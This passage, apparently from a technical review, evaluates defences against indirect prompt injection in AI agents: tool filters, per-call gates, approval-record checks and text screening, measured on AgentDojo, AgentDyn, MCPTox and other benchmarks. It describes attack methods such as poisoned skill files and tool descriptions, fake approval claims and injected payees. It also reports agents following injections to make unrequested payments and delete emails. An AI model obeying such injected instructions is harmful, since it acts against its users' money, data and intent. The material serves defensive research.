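Two of the seven failed repairs resulted directly from a list that was too short, because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source. In two more, the runner proposed the correct edit and was refused, but the work never reached the patcher. In the other three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time. In ordinary use, a user could approve a missing permission, but the researchers switched approvals off for the test.

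CapScope also has a gap that no tool list can close. Running a project's tests executes the project's code, so an attacker who can change that code can act through a permitted test command. Bouras and colleagues leave this problem to a sandbox around the process.

### AgentDojo's tool filter

The tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues included in AgentDojo has the model choose its own tools for each task. *ToolFence* (2026), a study of authorisation for agents that includes its own implementation of the filter, sets out the procedure:

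1. The software gives the model the user's task and the full list of tools, and asks which ones are relevant. The model has not yet read any email, file or web page.
2. The software extracts the names from the answer and discards any that don't match a real tool.
3. A fresh conversation begins with the user's task and the names of the chosen tools. The agent receives the definitions of those tools only.

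The filter suits many AgentDojo tasks, because the user only needs to read something and the attacker needs to change or send something.

In the original 2024 tests, the filter reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.5%. The structure of the benchmark predicts roughly this result. Suppose the filter makes no difference in the 17% of test cases where the task's own tools are enough for the attack, and stops every attack in the rest. If attacks in the 17% succeed at the average rate, the overall rate will be

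$$0.17 \times 47.7\% \approx 8.1\%.$$

The close match may be partly luck, because attack success varies greatly between AgentDojo's environments. But it suggests that the filter could not have stopped most of the remaining attacks, even with a perfect choice of tools.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* recomputed GPT-4o's scores on 76 of the 97 tasks, because it had set the rest aside to develop its own method. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) ran the filter on three open-weights models, apparently with the newer, 949-pair version of the benchmark. The table shows both sets of results for AgentDojo's standard attack.

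| Model | Filter | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 45.7% | 67.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 6.5% | 69.7% | 56.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 26.5% | 61.9% | 56.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 5.7% | 64.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 22.2% | 49.5% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 5.6% | 44.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 29.8% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
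| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 7.9% | 72.2% | 65.5% |

The filter removed 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the model. GPT-4o's attack success rate of 6.5% is not clearly different from the other models' rates, since its 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 9.3% after accounting for the relatedness of attacks on the same task. The rates against the standard attack are a better guide than the averages Yu and colleagues put forward. Those averages are much lower, at 1.7% to 2.6%, but they include two weaker attacks and count the runs with no attack as a fourth case with no successes.

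The effect on legitimate work varied more. With the filter, GPT-4o completed two more of the 76 tasks and gpt-oss-120b completed three more of 97, but both gains are small enough to ignore. Llama completed five fewer and Qwen eleven fewer. Yu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's long reasoning causes more mistakes when a defence complicates the task. They may be right, but a more direct explanation would be that the filter left out tools the tasks needed, and they don't report how often that happened.

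Utility under attack hardly changed on the three open-weights models, even where benign utility fell. The filter probably caused some tasks to fail by withholding tools and let others succeed by stopping the attacker from diverting the agent. An evaluation that reported only utility under attack would have missed Qwen's loss of eleven tasks. On a single environment with 16 tasks, *NOMOS* reports an even larger drop in benign utility, from 79.2% to 58.3%, as attack success fell from 46.5% to 11.8%.

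### What a chosen list leaves out

The auditing study also generated its own tool lists. GPT-5.2 received the user's request, the agent's system message and a description of every tool, and named the tools that the task plausibly needed. On average it chose 4.1 tools from catalogues of 11 to 28. To see how often the lists omitted something, the study then checked them against the tool calls in GPT-4o's recorded attack-free runs.

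The lists covered 91.5% of the recorded calls, but only 84.9% of the runs had every call covered. The second figure is lower because a task usually takes several calls, and a single missing tool can stop it. On the 76 test tasks, the lists would have blocked at least one call in 16.2% of legitimate runs. If every such run failed, benign utility would fall from 67.1% to 60.1%, though the drop would probably be smaller for a live agent.

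The study counts an attack as stopped if the lists would have blocked the first call that could do harm, ignoring earlier calls that only look up the user's own data. By this measure, the attack success rate falls from 45.7% to 9.6%. Replay tends to overstate security, but the 9.6% is close to the 6.5% that AgentDojo's filter achieved in live runs, and the intervals overlap.

Many of the omitted tools only read data. The study classified 44 of AgentDojo's 69 distinct tools as reading the user's own data with no outside effect, and tried permitting all 44 for every task. The table shows the results for this approach and for two stricter versions that also check calls. One adds rules on arguments, such as requiring that the recipient be named in the request, and the other also requires the steps to happen in the planned order.

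| Restriction, in replay | Attacks not stopped | Legitimate tasks with a call flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Chosen tools plus all local reads | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, with rules on arguments | 4.3% | 25.4% |
| The same, with rules on arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.6% |

Permitting local reads nearly halved the number of affected tasks without letting through any additional harmful steps. This exemption is easy to implement, but it depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. Fetching a web page, for example, can send data out through the address, even though it looks like reading. Exempting that tool as well raised the strictest version's attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.8%.

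The rules on arguments interfere with more legitimate tasks than the study's summary suggests. According to the summary, this version blocks 8.8% of legitimate tasks, the same as the list alone, because the software only flags calls with suspicious arguments and sends them for review. But the 4.3% attack success rate assumes that flagged calls don't run. On that assumption, this version interferes with the 25.4% of legitimate tasks in which something was flagged. In one set of runs, having a reasoning model review the flagged calls reduced this share from 27.6% to 21.1%. The reviewer never saw the contents of emails or files, and it approved none of the 226 harmful calls it was given.

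All these results are for a 2024 agent. In a live pilot with GPT-5.2 as the agent and no defence, none of the 20 attacks succeeded, although the injected text reached the model every time. There were no successful attacks to prevent, so the study did not go on to test its gate in live runs.

### Tasks that reveal their tools along the way

AgentDojo is an easy test for a tool list written before the agent starts work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it learns while working. For most of the rest, the user's request is enough to predict every tool the agent will need.

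Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, consists of 60 tasks in which the plan has to change. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy something, and the shop's checkout page says it has emailed a verification code. The agent now needs to read the user's mail, which the user never mentioned. Every task includes at least one third-party instruction like this that is genuine and necessary. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has an average of 33 tools. The benchmark pairs the tasks with 28 attacker goals to give 560 test cases across shopping, software repositories and daily errands.

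AgentDyn reports benign utility, utility under attack and attack success in separate columns and tables, and the tool filter produces zeros in all of them. A zero for utility means the agent completed none of the users' tasks, while a zero for attack success means no attacker achieved a goal. The table shows the measures side by side for the four main models, and each pair gives the rate without the filter, then with it.

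| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% → 8.3% | 55.5% → 4.9% | 37.8% → 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% → 1.7% | 57.0% → 0.9% | 20.6% → 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% → 1.7% | 55.4% → 0.5% | 11.9% → 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% → 5.0% | 6.2% → 4.7% | 11.9% → 2.5% |

With the filter, GPT-4o completed 5 of 60 legitimate tasks instead of 32. None of the 12 models in the full results completed any shopping tasks. Li and colleagues found that the filter usually removed tools the agent would need later, because those tools looked unnecessary from the user's request. Debenedetti and colleagues predicted this failure in 2024, but it was mostly hidden in the AgentDojo results.

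The low attack success rates are weak evidence of protection, because an agent that gets stuck at the checkout may never open the page containing the injection. Li and colleagues attribute the low rates of most defences on GPT-4o to excessive restriction. Their results don't separate attacks that the missing tools stopped from attacks that the agent never encountered. Testers could separate them by recording whether the injected text reached the model, as the GPT-5.2 pilot did.

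A list fixed by role might do better on these tasks, because a shopping assistant's role could include reading mail whatever the user happened to ask for. It would also leave more tools for an attacker to use. Li and colleagues did not test one, but they did test other defences that restrict actions:

| Defence on GPT-4o | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
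| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else, so the program can't adapt to what the agent finds. It completed no tasks with any of the 12 models. Progent can update its permissions during a run, but it had trouble choosing them accurately from so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a second component can accept departures from it during the run, which preserved more than half of GPT-4o's benign utility. But with any such flexibility, the decision to permit another tool comes after the agent has read outside content, when an attacker may be able to influence that decision.

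AgentDyn is an extreme case because every task in it requires a change of plan, compared with 6% of tasks in AgentDojo. Most real workloads presumably fall somewhere in between, so neither benchmark directly shows how many of an operator's tasks a filter would break. The operator can estimate this by recording which tools past tasks needed and checking how often the filter would have chosen all of them.

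The filter is an especially poor trade-off for newer models on tasks like these. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.7% of the users' tasks under attack, and 0.9% of the attacks succeeded. With it, both figures fell to zero. Even attacks that Li and colleagues adapted to the benchmark's scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time against the undefended model. They acknowledge that the attacks are weak by the standards of current models. The filter could therefore be more useful against a stronger attacker, but it would still prevent the model from completing users' tasks.

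## Tests of gates that check each call

A gate that checks each call can stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, because it also looks at the arguments. When a banking agent proposes a payment, the gate holds the call while a rule compares the account number with facts the attacker should not be able to change, such as the account numbers in the user's messages. The gate then allows the call, holds it for a person's approval, or rejects it. If the call is rejected, the model receives an error and can try something else.

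Gates differ mainly in where the rules come from. A company can write one set of rules that applies to every task. A model can instead write new rules for each task from the user's request, which ordinary code then applies. A model can also judge each call directly, as Shaw's LLMJudge does.

### Turning a written policy into fixed rules

*NOMOS* presents a compiler that turns a company's written policy into fixed rules. The compiler splits the policy into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list, such as whether the user has named the payee, and to the tools that the condition should govern. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that most runs agree on. A gate then enforces these rules without using a model. It decides on each call in about three microseconds, using the user's messages and the fields of real tool results,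 and ignores any claims in the agent's output.

Some of the rules the model writes cannot work. For example, a retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Ordinary code in the compiler finds such faults by comparing the rules with the tool definitions. In this case, it exempted the two lookup tools. With all these checks switched off, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for the retailer could not work.

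Those two policies come from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark without attacks. On the airline tasks, the gate cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The estimated chance of completing a task three times in a row rose from 23% to 37%. A call that breaks the airline's rules usually makes the task fail, so refusing it gives the agent a chance to recover.

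### Results on AgentDojo's banking tasks

AgentDojo has no written policy, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each environment. The banking page compiled into three rules:

- Money may go only to a payee whom the user has named or who appears in the account's transaction history.
- A new password has to come from the user.
- The user must have asked for the change.

The agent ran on gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open-weights model. Each defence went through 288 attack trials and 48 legitimate ones. Progent ran separately on the same tasks, using rules that a model wrote from each user request.

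| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Untrusted text marked as data | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| User's request repeated | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, rules written for each task | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| Gate compiled from the written policy | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

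The model still proposed a call with the attacker's account or password in 122 of the 288 trials, and the gate refused all of these calls. In another attack, the researchers claimed that the user had approved the payment and that the payee was already known. This attack succeeded in 50 of 144 trials without the gate and in none with it. This result follows from the gate's design, because a claim in a document does not change the transaction history.

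The 8.3-point loss of benign utility amounts to four of the 48 legitimate trials, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The gate refused only three calls in those trials. Two refusals stopped the agent from paying a real bill whose account number appeared only in the bill file. The third stopped a refund that the agent had wrongly addressed to the user's own account. Some of the loss is therefore ordinary variation in the model's behaviour. But the researchers had already revised the policy once, after its first version blocked legitimate tasks, so a policy written without that revision might reduce benign utility further. The tool filter reduced benign utility by 20.8 points and stopped fewer attacks.

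All 16 of Progent's failures came from requests that didn't give the recipient's account number. Twelve came from two requests to pay a bill, and four from requests to send a refund. Rules derived from the request alone could not specify the right account, so they allowed the attacker's number. The compiled policy refused the attacker's number however the user phrased the request, but in one of the bill tasks it also refused the real payment.

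This comparison is somewhat unfair to Progent. The 26-billion-parameter model that ran the agent also wrote Progent's rules, without being given the bank's policy. The Progent paper reports that generated rules reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 1.0% and lowered utility by three points. The banking result therefore mostly shows the value of having a written policy, and is weaker evidence about which system enforces rules better.

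The researchers used the same three rules with a second agent model, Llama 3.3 70B. Attack success fell from 44.1% to zero, and benign utility fell from 37.5% to 35.4%. The model proposed the attacker's call in 40.7% of the gated trials, and the gate blocked it each time.

### Payments to known payees

The count of zero includes only attacks that achieved the attacker's goal. In 8 of the 288 gated trials, the injection still caused a payment that the user had not requested. One attack tries to make the agent send the attacker a payment whose description contains the account number of the user's recent dinner companion. In most of these eight trials, the agent paid the companion instead. The companion was in the transaction history, so the payment satisfied the first rule. It also satisfied the third rule, because the gate treats any payment to a known payee as one that the user requested.

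With Llama, this happened in 11 of 140 trials and involved $41,250. Most of that sum came from four $10,000 instalments in a task where the user had only asked a question. The attacker received nothing, but the user would have lost the money. *NOMOS* suggests a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but does not test one.

An attacker might also become a known payee by sending the user a small sum first. AgentDojo's injections can edit the text of existing transactions but cannot create new ones, so the benchmark does not test this attack.

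### When the task depends on what the agent reads

The gate's cost varied widely between AgentDojo's environments, again with gemma-4-26B-A4B as the agent.

| Environment | Attack success, without → with gate | Benign utility, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

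In Slack, the agent completed 3 of 21 legitimate tasks with the gate and 19 without it. The policy lets the agent fetch a link or message a channel only if the user has named it. A user who asks for a summary of the article Bob posted has not named the link, so the agent has to find it by reading messages. The agent would find an attacker's link the same way, so the policy blocks both.

An earlier set of Slack rules had much higher benign utility, at 57.1%, but it let 15 of 105 attacks through. One of its rules checked an argument called "recipient", and the model had attached that rule to tools whose arguments have other names, such as "channel". On those tools the rule never blocked anything. A new check in the compiler found the mismatch and substituted a broader rule, which stopped all the attacks and most of the legitimate work. A tester who finds that a gate blocks little legitimate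 work should therefore confirm that every rule can block a call.

Four of the five successful attacks in Travel made the agent recommend a hotel, which needs no tool call. In the fifth, the user had asked for an email, and the gate let the agent create the attacker's calendar event because the compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change. The written policy was stricter than the compiled rule.

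### Checking a call against an approval record

Fixed rules can allow exceptions if a trustworthy record shows when an exception applies. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this for agents that maintain computer networks. The agent reads a ticket, log or chat message and chooses one of six simulated tools. Many of the attacks include a claim that a manager or vendor has already approved a change to the network's configuration.

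The gate ignores that text and consults a separate approval record. It allows the change only if the record shows:

- an approved status and a change request number;
- a maintenance window that is currently open;
- the same tool, device and configuration patch as in the proposed call.

If anything differs, the gate runs a harmless action instead, such as fetching logs. The tests used three small local models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), and the table combines their results.

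| Restriction | Attack trials in which an unsafe action ran | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198 of 240 | 30 of 30 |
| Second pass by the same model, judging the call | 24 of 240 | Not tested |
| Configuration tool always blocked | 12 of 240 | 0 of 30 |
| Check against the approval record | 0 of 240 | 30 of 30 |

Blocking the configuration tool outright stopped every approved change, and it missed 12 attacks that asked for a confidential map of the network.

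The set-up guaranteed the approval check's result of zero, because no attack scenario had a valid approval and the attacker could not edit the record. The study also reports that the gated agents took a useful action in 99.2% of attack trials. That figure makes the gate look better than it is, because fetching logs usually counts as useful and the gate often substituted that action for the model's choice.

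Shayoni and colleagues also tested the gate on faulty approvals, without a language model. From each of ten approved changes they made nine faulty versions, with errors such as the wrong device, an expired window or a missing request number. The gate allowed all ten correct versions and denied all 90 faulty ones, which confirms that the code compares the fields correctly. The gate would still allow an attacker's change if the record wrongly approved it because somebody had tampered with the record or entered it carelessly. The researchers treated such failures as outside the study's scope.

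The model that judged calls did much worse, even though its input excluded the attacker's text. It received the task, the proposed call and a general policy, but not the approval record, so it could not check whether a change was approved. The protection depended heavily on the model, as the unsafe action ran in 28.8% of attack trials with Qwen and in none with Llama.

A judge also takes time. *NOMOS* compared its compiled rules with a judge that reads the whole conversation before each state-changing call. On the airline tasks, the agent had similar success with both, but the average run took 37.1 seconds with the judge and 21.3 seconds with the rules. When a local model served as the judge, the agent completed 16% of the tasks in all five attempts, half the share it completed with the rules.

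### Rules that a model writes for each task

In *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the rules and the user is asked to confirm them. Suppose the user wants the agent to summarise some blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. Before the agent opens anything, the model proposes to allow the blog's website, the reports folder, and the tools for fetching, reading and writing, and to deny shell commands. The user can edit this list but cannot relax a set of permanent rules, such as one that protects stored passwords and keys. The gate then denies any call that matches a forbidden item, allows a call if every part of it is on the permitted list, and otherwise asks the user.

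ClawGuard also removes secrets from tool arguments and results, and uses a model to inspect each new skill (a file of instructions and scripts that extends the agent). The results therefore measure the combined effect of these defences and the check on each call. Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard on OpenClaw with five models and six benchmarks. In three of the benchmarks, the attack is in content that the agent retrieves, and at most 6.2% of these attacks succeeded even without a defence. With ClawGuard, none succeeded except on InjecAgent, where five succeeded when the agent used DeepSeek and one when it used Qwen. The paper's introduction nevertheless claims a perfect score.

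The other three benchmarks hide instructions in skill files (SkillInject) or in the descriptions and responses of MCP tools (MCPTox and MCP Security Bench). These attacks are more effective because the instructions look like part of how a tool is supposed to work. The table shows attack success without and with ClawGuard.

| Model | SkillInject | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% → 13.1% | 66.4% → 16.4% | 68.9% → 12.9% |
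| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.3% → 10.7% | 39.5% → 13.0% | 17.1% → 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.5% → 11.9% | 38.1% → 10.3% | 30.4% → 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.8% → 6.0% | 35.6% → 12.8% | 0.7% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% → 0% | 9.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Unlike a fixed rule, this gate depends on the agent's own model, which inspects the skills and writes the rules that code enforces the same way every time. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models more often mistook malicious behaviour for part of the task.

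Some of the remaining failures would be hard for any call check to stop, because the agent uses the same tools and files as it would for the honest task. In one, a skill file tells the agent to give certain websites a high score in a review. In another, it tells the agent to delete paragraphs on certain subjects while editing a document. Zhao and colleagues list six such cases and say the attacks succeeded with every model, but their results show no successes with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

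In the security tests, the software refused every call that needed user approval. Under that policy, the agent kept 87.4% of its original success on legitimate web, operating-system and coding tasks. With up to three approvals per task it kept 95.1%, but nobody measured attack success with a user who approves calls. The 87.4% is therefore the right figure to compare with the attack results. Success fell most on web tasks, where the agent kept 78.5%. Token use rose by about 5% on average.

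### Reconstructing each argument

*APEX* (2026) also has a model prepare for each task in advance, but the model writes something closer to a recipe, which the paper calls a contract. If a user asks the agent to email whichever supplier in a spreadsheet has the lowest quote, the contract permits one email and specifies how to find its recipient. When the agent proposes the email, the gate works out the address again from the recorded spreadsheet and compares the two. An email with an additional recipient fails the comparison. In principle this avoids the problem with the Slack rules, because a target can come from content the agent reads, as long as the task specifies which target. An attacker who can write to the spreadsheet can still become the recipient by entering the lowest quote, much as Mallory could fill in the payee field of an invoice.

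The system also places unique markers, called decoys, in the content the agent reads. If a decoy appears in a proposed call, the model took a value from somewhere the contract does not allow. The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both the agent and the defence. The table gives rates without and with the defence.

| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
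| AgentDojo | 17.0% → 0% | 73.8% → 80.3% | 88.7% → 86.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 59.8% → 0% | 71.2% → 85.1% | 88.2% → 90.2% |
| MCPTox | 36.2% → 0% | 41.3% → 75.5% | 69.2% → 66.7% |
| SkillInject | 28.9% → 0.6% | 83.3% → 78.9% | 82.2% → 81.1% |

Attack success was also zero on two other benchmarks, one for MCP tools and one for combinations of skills. The study compared 13 other defences, and the best defences scored almost the same on AgentDojo. Progent let through 0.6% of attacks and completed one more legitimate task than *APEX* did. It lost only one of 97 tasks compared with no defence, whereas it lost 8 of 48 trials in the NOMOS banking test. The environments differ, but the gap supports the suspicion that the smaller model wrote poor rules.

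The differences were larger on MCPTox. On a subset of its cases, ClawGuard let through 15.6% of the original attacks, in line with its developers' own results for most models. When an automated method rewrote the poisoned tool descriptions, ClawGuard's rate rose to 39.6%, while APEX still let none through. APEX also let none through in two similar tests, on Agent Security Bench and SkillInject. These methods mainly try to improve an attack's wording or disguise, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who looks for harmful actions that the contract permits.

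Removing the contract check raised attack success on Agent Security Bench from zero to 57.6%, but removing the decoys left it at zero. On MCPTox, attack success was 4.2% without the contract check and 6.5% without the decoys, so each stopped attacks that the other missed.

On Agent Security Bench, APEX used fewer tokens than Task Shield, in which a model judges whether each action serves the user's request, but on MCPTox and SkillInject it used more than most alternatives. APEX cannot fully handle a request such as carrying out the to-do items in an email, because nobody can write the contract before reading the email.

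### Whether a call check acts too late

*LivePI* screens text before the model reads it, on the grounds that a call check alone acts too late, after an injection may already have shaped the model's plan and answer. The screening looks for suspicious patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. The call check that follows can also send a call to a person.

The researchers ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with email and chat test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Without the defence, the share of the 169 attacks that succeeded ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded on all five models, partly because OpenClaw gives group members' messages the same role tag as the user's own. The researchers tested the defence only with GPT-5.3-Codex, where it reduced the attack success rate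 from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of legitimate tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one. The researchers had written seven of the rules for this environment, and they warn that stricter rules would interrupt more work.

These results are for both layers together, so they do not show that the screening was necessary. All five of the attackers' goals require an action, such as sending files or disabling a firewall, so a call check alone could in principle stop them all. In four attacks, the harmful code runs when the agent installs a software package. *LivePI* notes that such code bypasses detection of suspicious text, so the call check presumably stopped those four.

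*APEX* takes the opposite view, that an injection does harm only when the agent acts on the outside world or releases an answer. On that view, a defence can ignore why the model proposed a payment, as long as the payment does not go through. The results of the NOMOS banking test fit this view well. The model often followed the injection, but no money reached the attacker, and the agent completed slightly more of the users' tasks than it did without the gate.

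The Workspace tests with Llama support the concern raised in *LivePI*. In nine trials, *NOMOS* refused every attempt to send the user's data out, but the model also followed the attacker's instructions to delete things, and it deleted 37 existing emails across eight of those trials. The deletion rule allowed this because it checked only whether the user had requested some change. In two trials, the model kept proposing forbidden actions until the conversation exceeded its maximum length, with 82 refusals in total. A call check has to cover every harmful action that a misled model might try, and even then the model may never return to the user's task.

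Restarting the agent can help with that last problem. After a refusal, *APEX* either repairs the call or hands the verified results to a fresh agent that has not read the injection. Without this step, attack success on Agent Security Bench stayed at zero, but utility under attack fell from 85.1% to 62.2%.

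## The same defence with models from several developers

Most of the gates described so far ran with only one or two agent models. Operators change models often, so they need to know which results would still hold with a new one. A fixed rule handles a given forbidden call the same way whichever model proposes it, as *NOMOS* found when it tried a second agent model. But models differ in how often they propose such calls, what they do after a refusal, and how much of the user's task they finish.

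### Fifteen models behind one gateway

Kodathala tested the aiAuthZ gateway with 15 models from ten developers. The eight attack scenarios come from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, chat, files and a shell. In two of the eight, the attack is in material that the agent retrieves, so the test is only partly about indirect injection. A model counted as refusing a scenario only if it made no dangerous call in any of five runs.

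| Developer | Scenarios with at least one dangerous call |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5: 0 of 8; Sonnet 5: 2 of 8; Opus 4.8: 4 of 8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2 of 8; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 5 of 8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini: 3 of 8; GPT-5.5: 4 of 8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 3 of 8; Kimi K2.5: 4 of 8 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 5 of 8 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra: 3 of 8 |
| MiniMax | M3: 2 of 8 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.5 Pro: 2 of 8 |
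| Z.ai | GLM 5.2: 2 of 8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Max: 3 of 4 |

Excluding Qwen3 Max, refusal rates ranged from 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 100% for Fable 5. Qwen3 Max refused 25%, but it finished only four scenarios because of its provider's rate limits. Rates varied about as much within developers as between them. Price did not predict refusal either. Opus 4.8 cost roughly 20 times as much per scenario as DeepSeek V4 Pro but refused in only one more scenario.

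Eight scenarios are too few to rank the models. Even the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is not statistically significant on Fisher's exact test (p ≈ 0.08). The scores are also worst cases, not failure rates for a single run.

With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls ran. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy denying a tool will obviously block calls to it, and argues that the useful result is that the outcome did not vary between models. In 44 of the 116 combinations of model and scenario, the model attempted a dangerous call and the gateway refused it. In the other 72, including all eight with Fable 5, the model did not attempt one.

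A model's own resistance can also change with the length of its input. Kodathala hid an instruction to leak data inside an otherwise harmless log, then lengthened the log from about 500 to 48,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at 500 tokens but attempted the leak at every greater length. Gemini 3 Flash attempted it only at 4,000 tokens. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B attempted it at every length, and GPT-5 mini never attempted it. The gateway, which checks the caller and the call but not the surrounding text, blocked all 12 attempts.

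### Whose authority the injected call carries

The zero for all 15 models depends on the caller not being the agent's owner. Kodathala registered the caller as someone else, and the policy allows only the owner to use the tools these attacks need. The result therefore doesn't cover injections that act under the owner's authority, such as one in an email that the owner asks the agent to read, because the role check lets those calls through.

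The full gateway blocked all nine cases tested from *Agents of Chaos*, but a version with argument rules and no check on the sender's identity blocked only four. In the other five, an impostor tried to use a tool that the owner legitimately uses, such as a shell, so no rule on arguments could distinguish the two people.

Kodathala's AgentDojo test covers injections under the user's own authority. It used 20 pairs from Banking, with Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash as the agents. The gateway blocked calls using its list of known payees, and Kodathala notes that any gate with the same list would have blocked the same calls. Without a defence, neither model let an attack succeed. The gateway cut benign utility from 100% to 80% on both models because it refused a single payment, so the percentages apparently come from only five legitimate tasks.

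The two models had the same attack success rate but differed in how many of the users' tasks they completed under attack. Fable 5 completed none when an injection was present, with or without a defence. Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% with no defence and 40% behind the gateway. Kodathala doesn't explain Fable 5's result. The model may have stopped work when it noticed the injection, in which case an attacker could block the user's task without hijacking the model. The gateway couldn't prevent that, because the model would make no forbidden call for it to refuse.

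### Finding out what stopped an attack

Some providers run a filter on their hosted models. If an attack on one of these models fails, the tester may not know whether the filter or the model stopped it. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) recorded which one did.

ChannelGuard filters text rather than restricting tool calls. It compares sentences with 20 known attack phrases whenever text passes between the user, the tools, the stored memory and the agents in a system. An attack counts as successful if a harmless marker appears in the final answer, so an attack can succeed without a forbidden tool call. The table covers 90 attacks per model, planted in tool results or stored memory.

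| Model | Stopped by provider's filter, no other defence | Handled by model, no other defence | Succeeded, no other defence | Stopped by ChannelGuard when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Azure | 54 | 36 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Only GPT-5 ran behind a provider's filter, the one on Microsoft's Azure service. Its result of zero successful attacks therefore reflects the model and the filter together. Hossain and colleagues call protection from the model or the provider "borrowed safety", because the application's developers don't control it and may lose it when they switch models or providers. They didn't run GPT-5 without the filter, so it is unknown how many of the 54 attacks the model would have resisted alone.

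In the Llama row, ChannelGuard stopped all 90 attacks, but the model had already resisted all 90 without it. The count of blocks therefore makes the defence look essential, even though it did not lower the attack success rate. A tester needs both the block count and the attack success rates with and without the gate, along with a record of any intervention by the provider.

The differences were larger when the attack was in the user's own message. It succeeded in 33% of runs on GPT-5 behind Azure's filter, and in 80% on Qwen and 77% on Llama, which had no provider filter. Hossain and colleagues present this as the change a team might see after moving to a model without a provider filter. But differences between the models may also have contributed, since the Qwen and Llama models are much smaller than GPT-5.

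Their more detailed results suggest that the filter explains only part of the gap. Of GPT-5's 30 runs, the attack succeeded in ten, the model handled 14, and Azure's filter stopped six. Even if all six had succeeded without the filter, the rate would have been

$$\frac{10+6}{30} \approx 53\%,$$

which is still well below the rates for Qwen and Llama. The two Claude models, which had no provider filter, didn't face this attack. A direct test would run one hosted model with its provider's filter on and off, where the provider allows that.

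ChannelGuard cut the success rate of these direct attacks to 3% on Qwen and 10% on Llama. It made almost no difference against reworded attacks, which succeeded 57% to 67% of the time on the three models tested. ChannelGuard and a fixed rule on tool calls both produce the same result for the same input whichever model runs the agent, but only ChannelGuard fails when the attacker rewords the instruction.

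### Tool restrictions against generated attacks

*AutoDojo* compares ten defences on five models, using both AgentDojo's fixed attack and attacks generated for each combination of model and defence. A separate language model generates these attacks by revising each injection over six rounds, given only how often earlier versions worked. The tests use 389 pairs of user and attacker tasks from Banking, Slack and Travel. They leave out Workspace, where agents in early trials often completed neither task.

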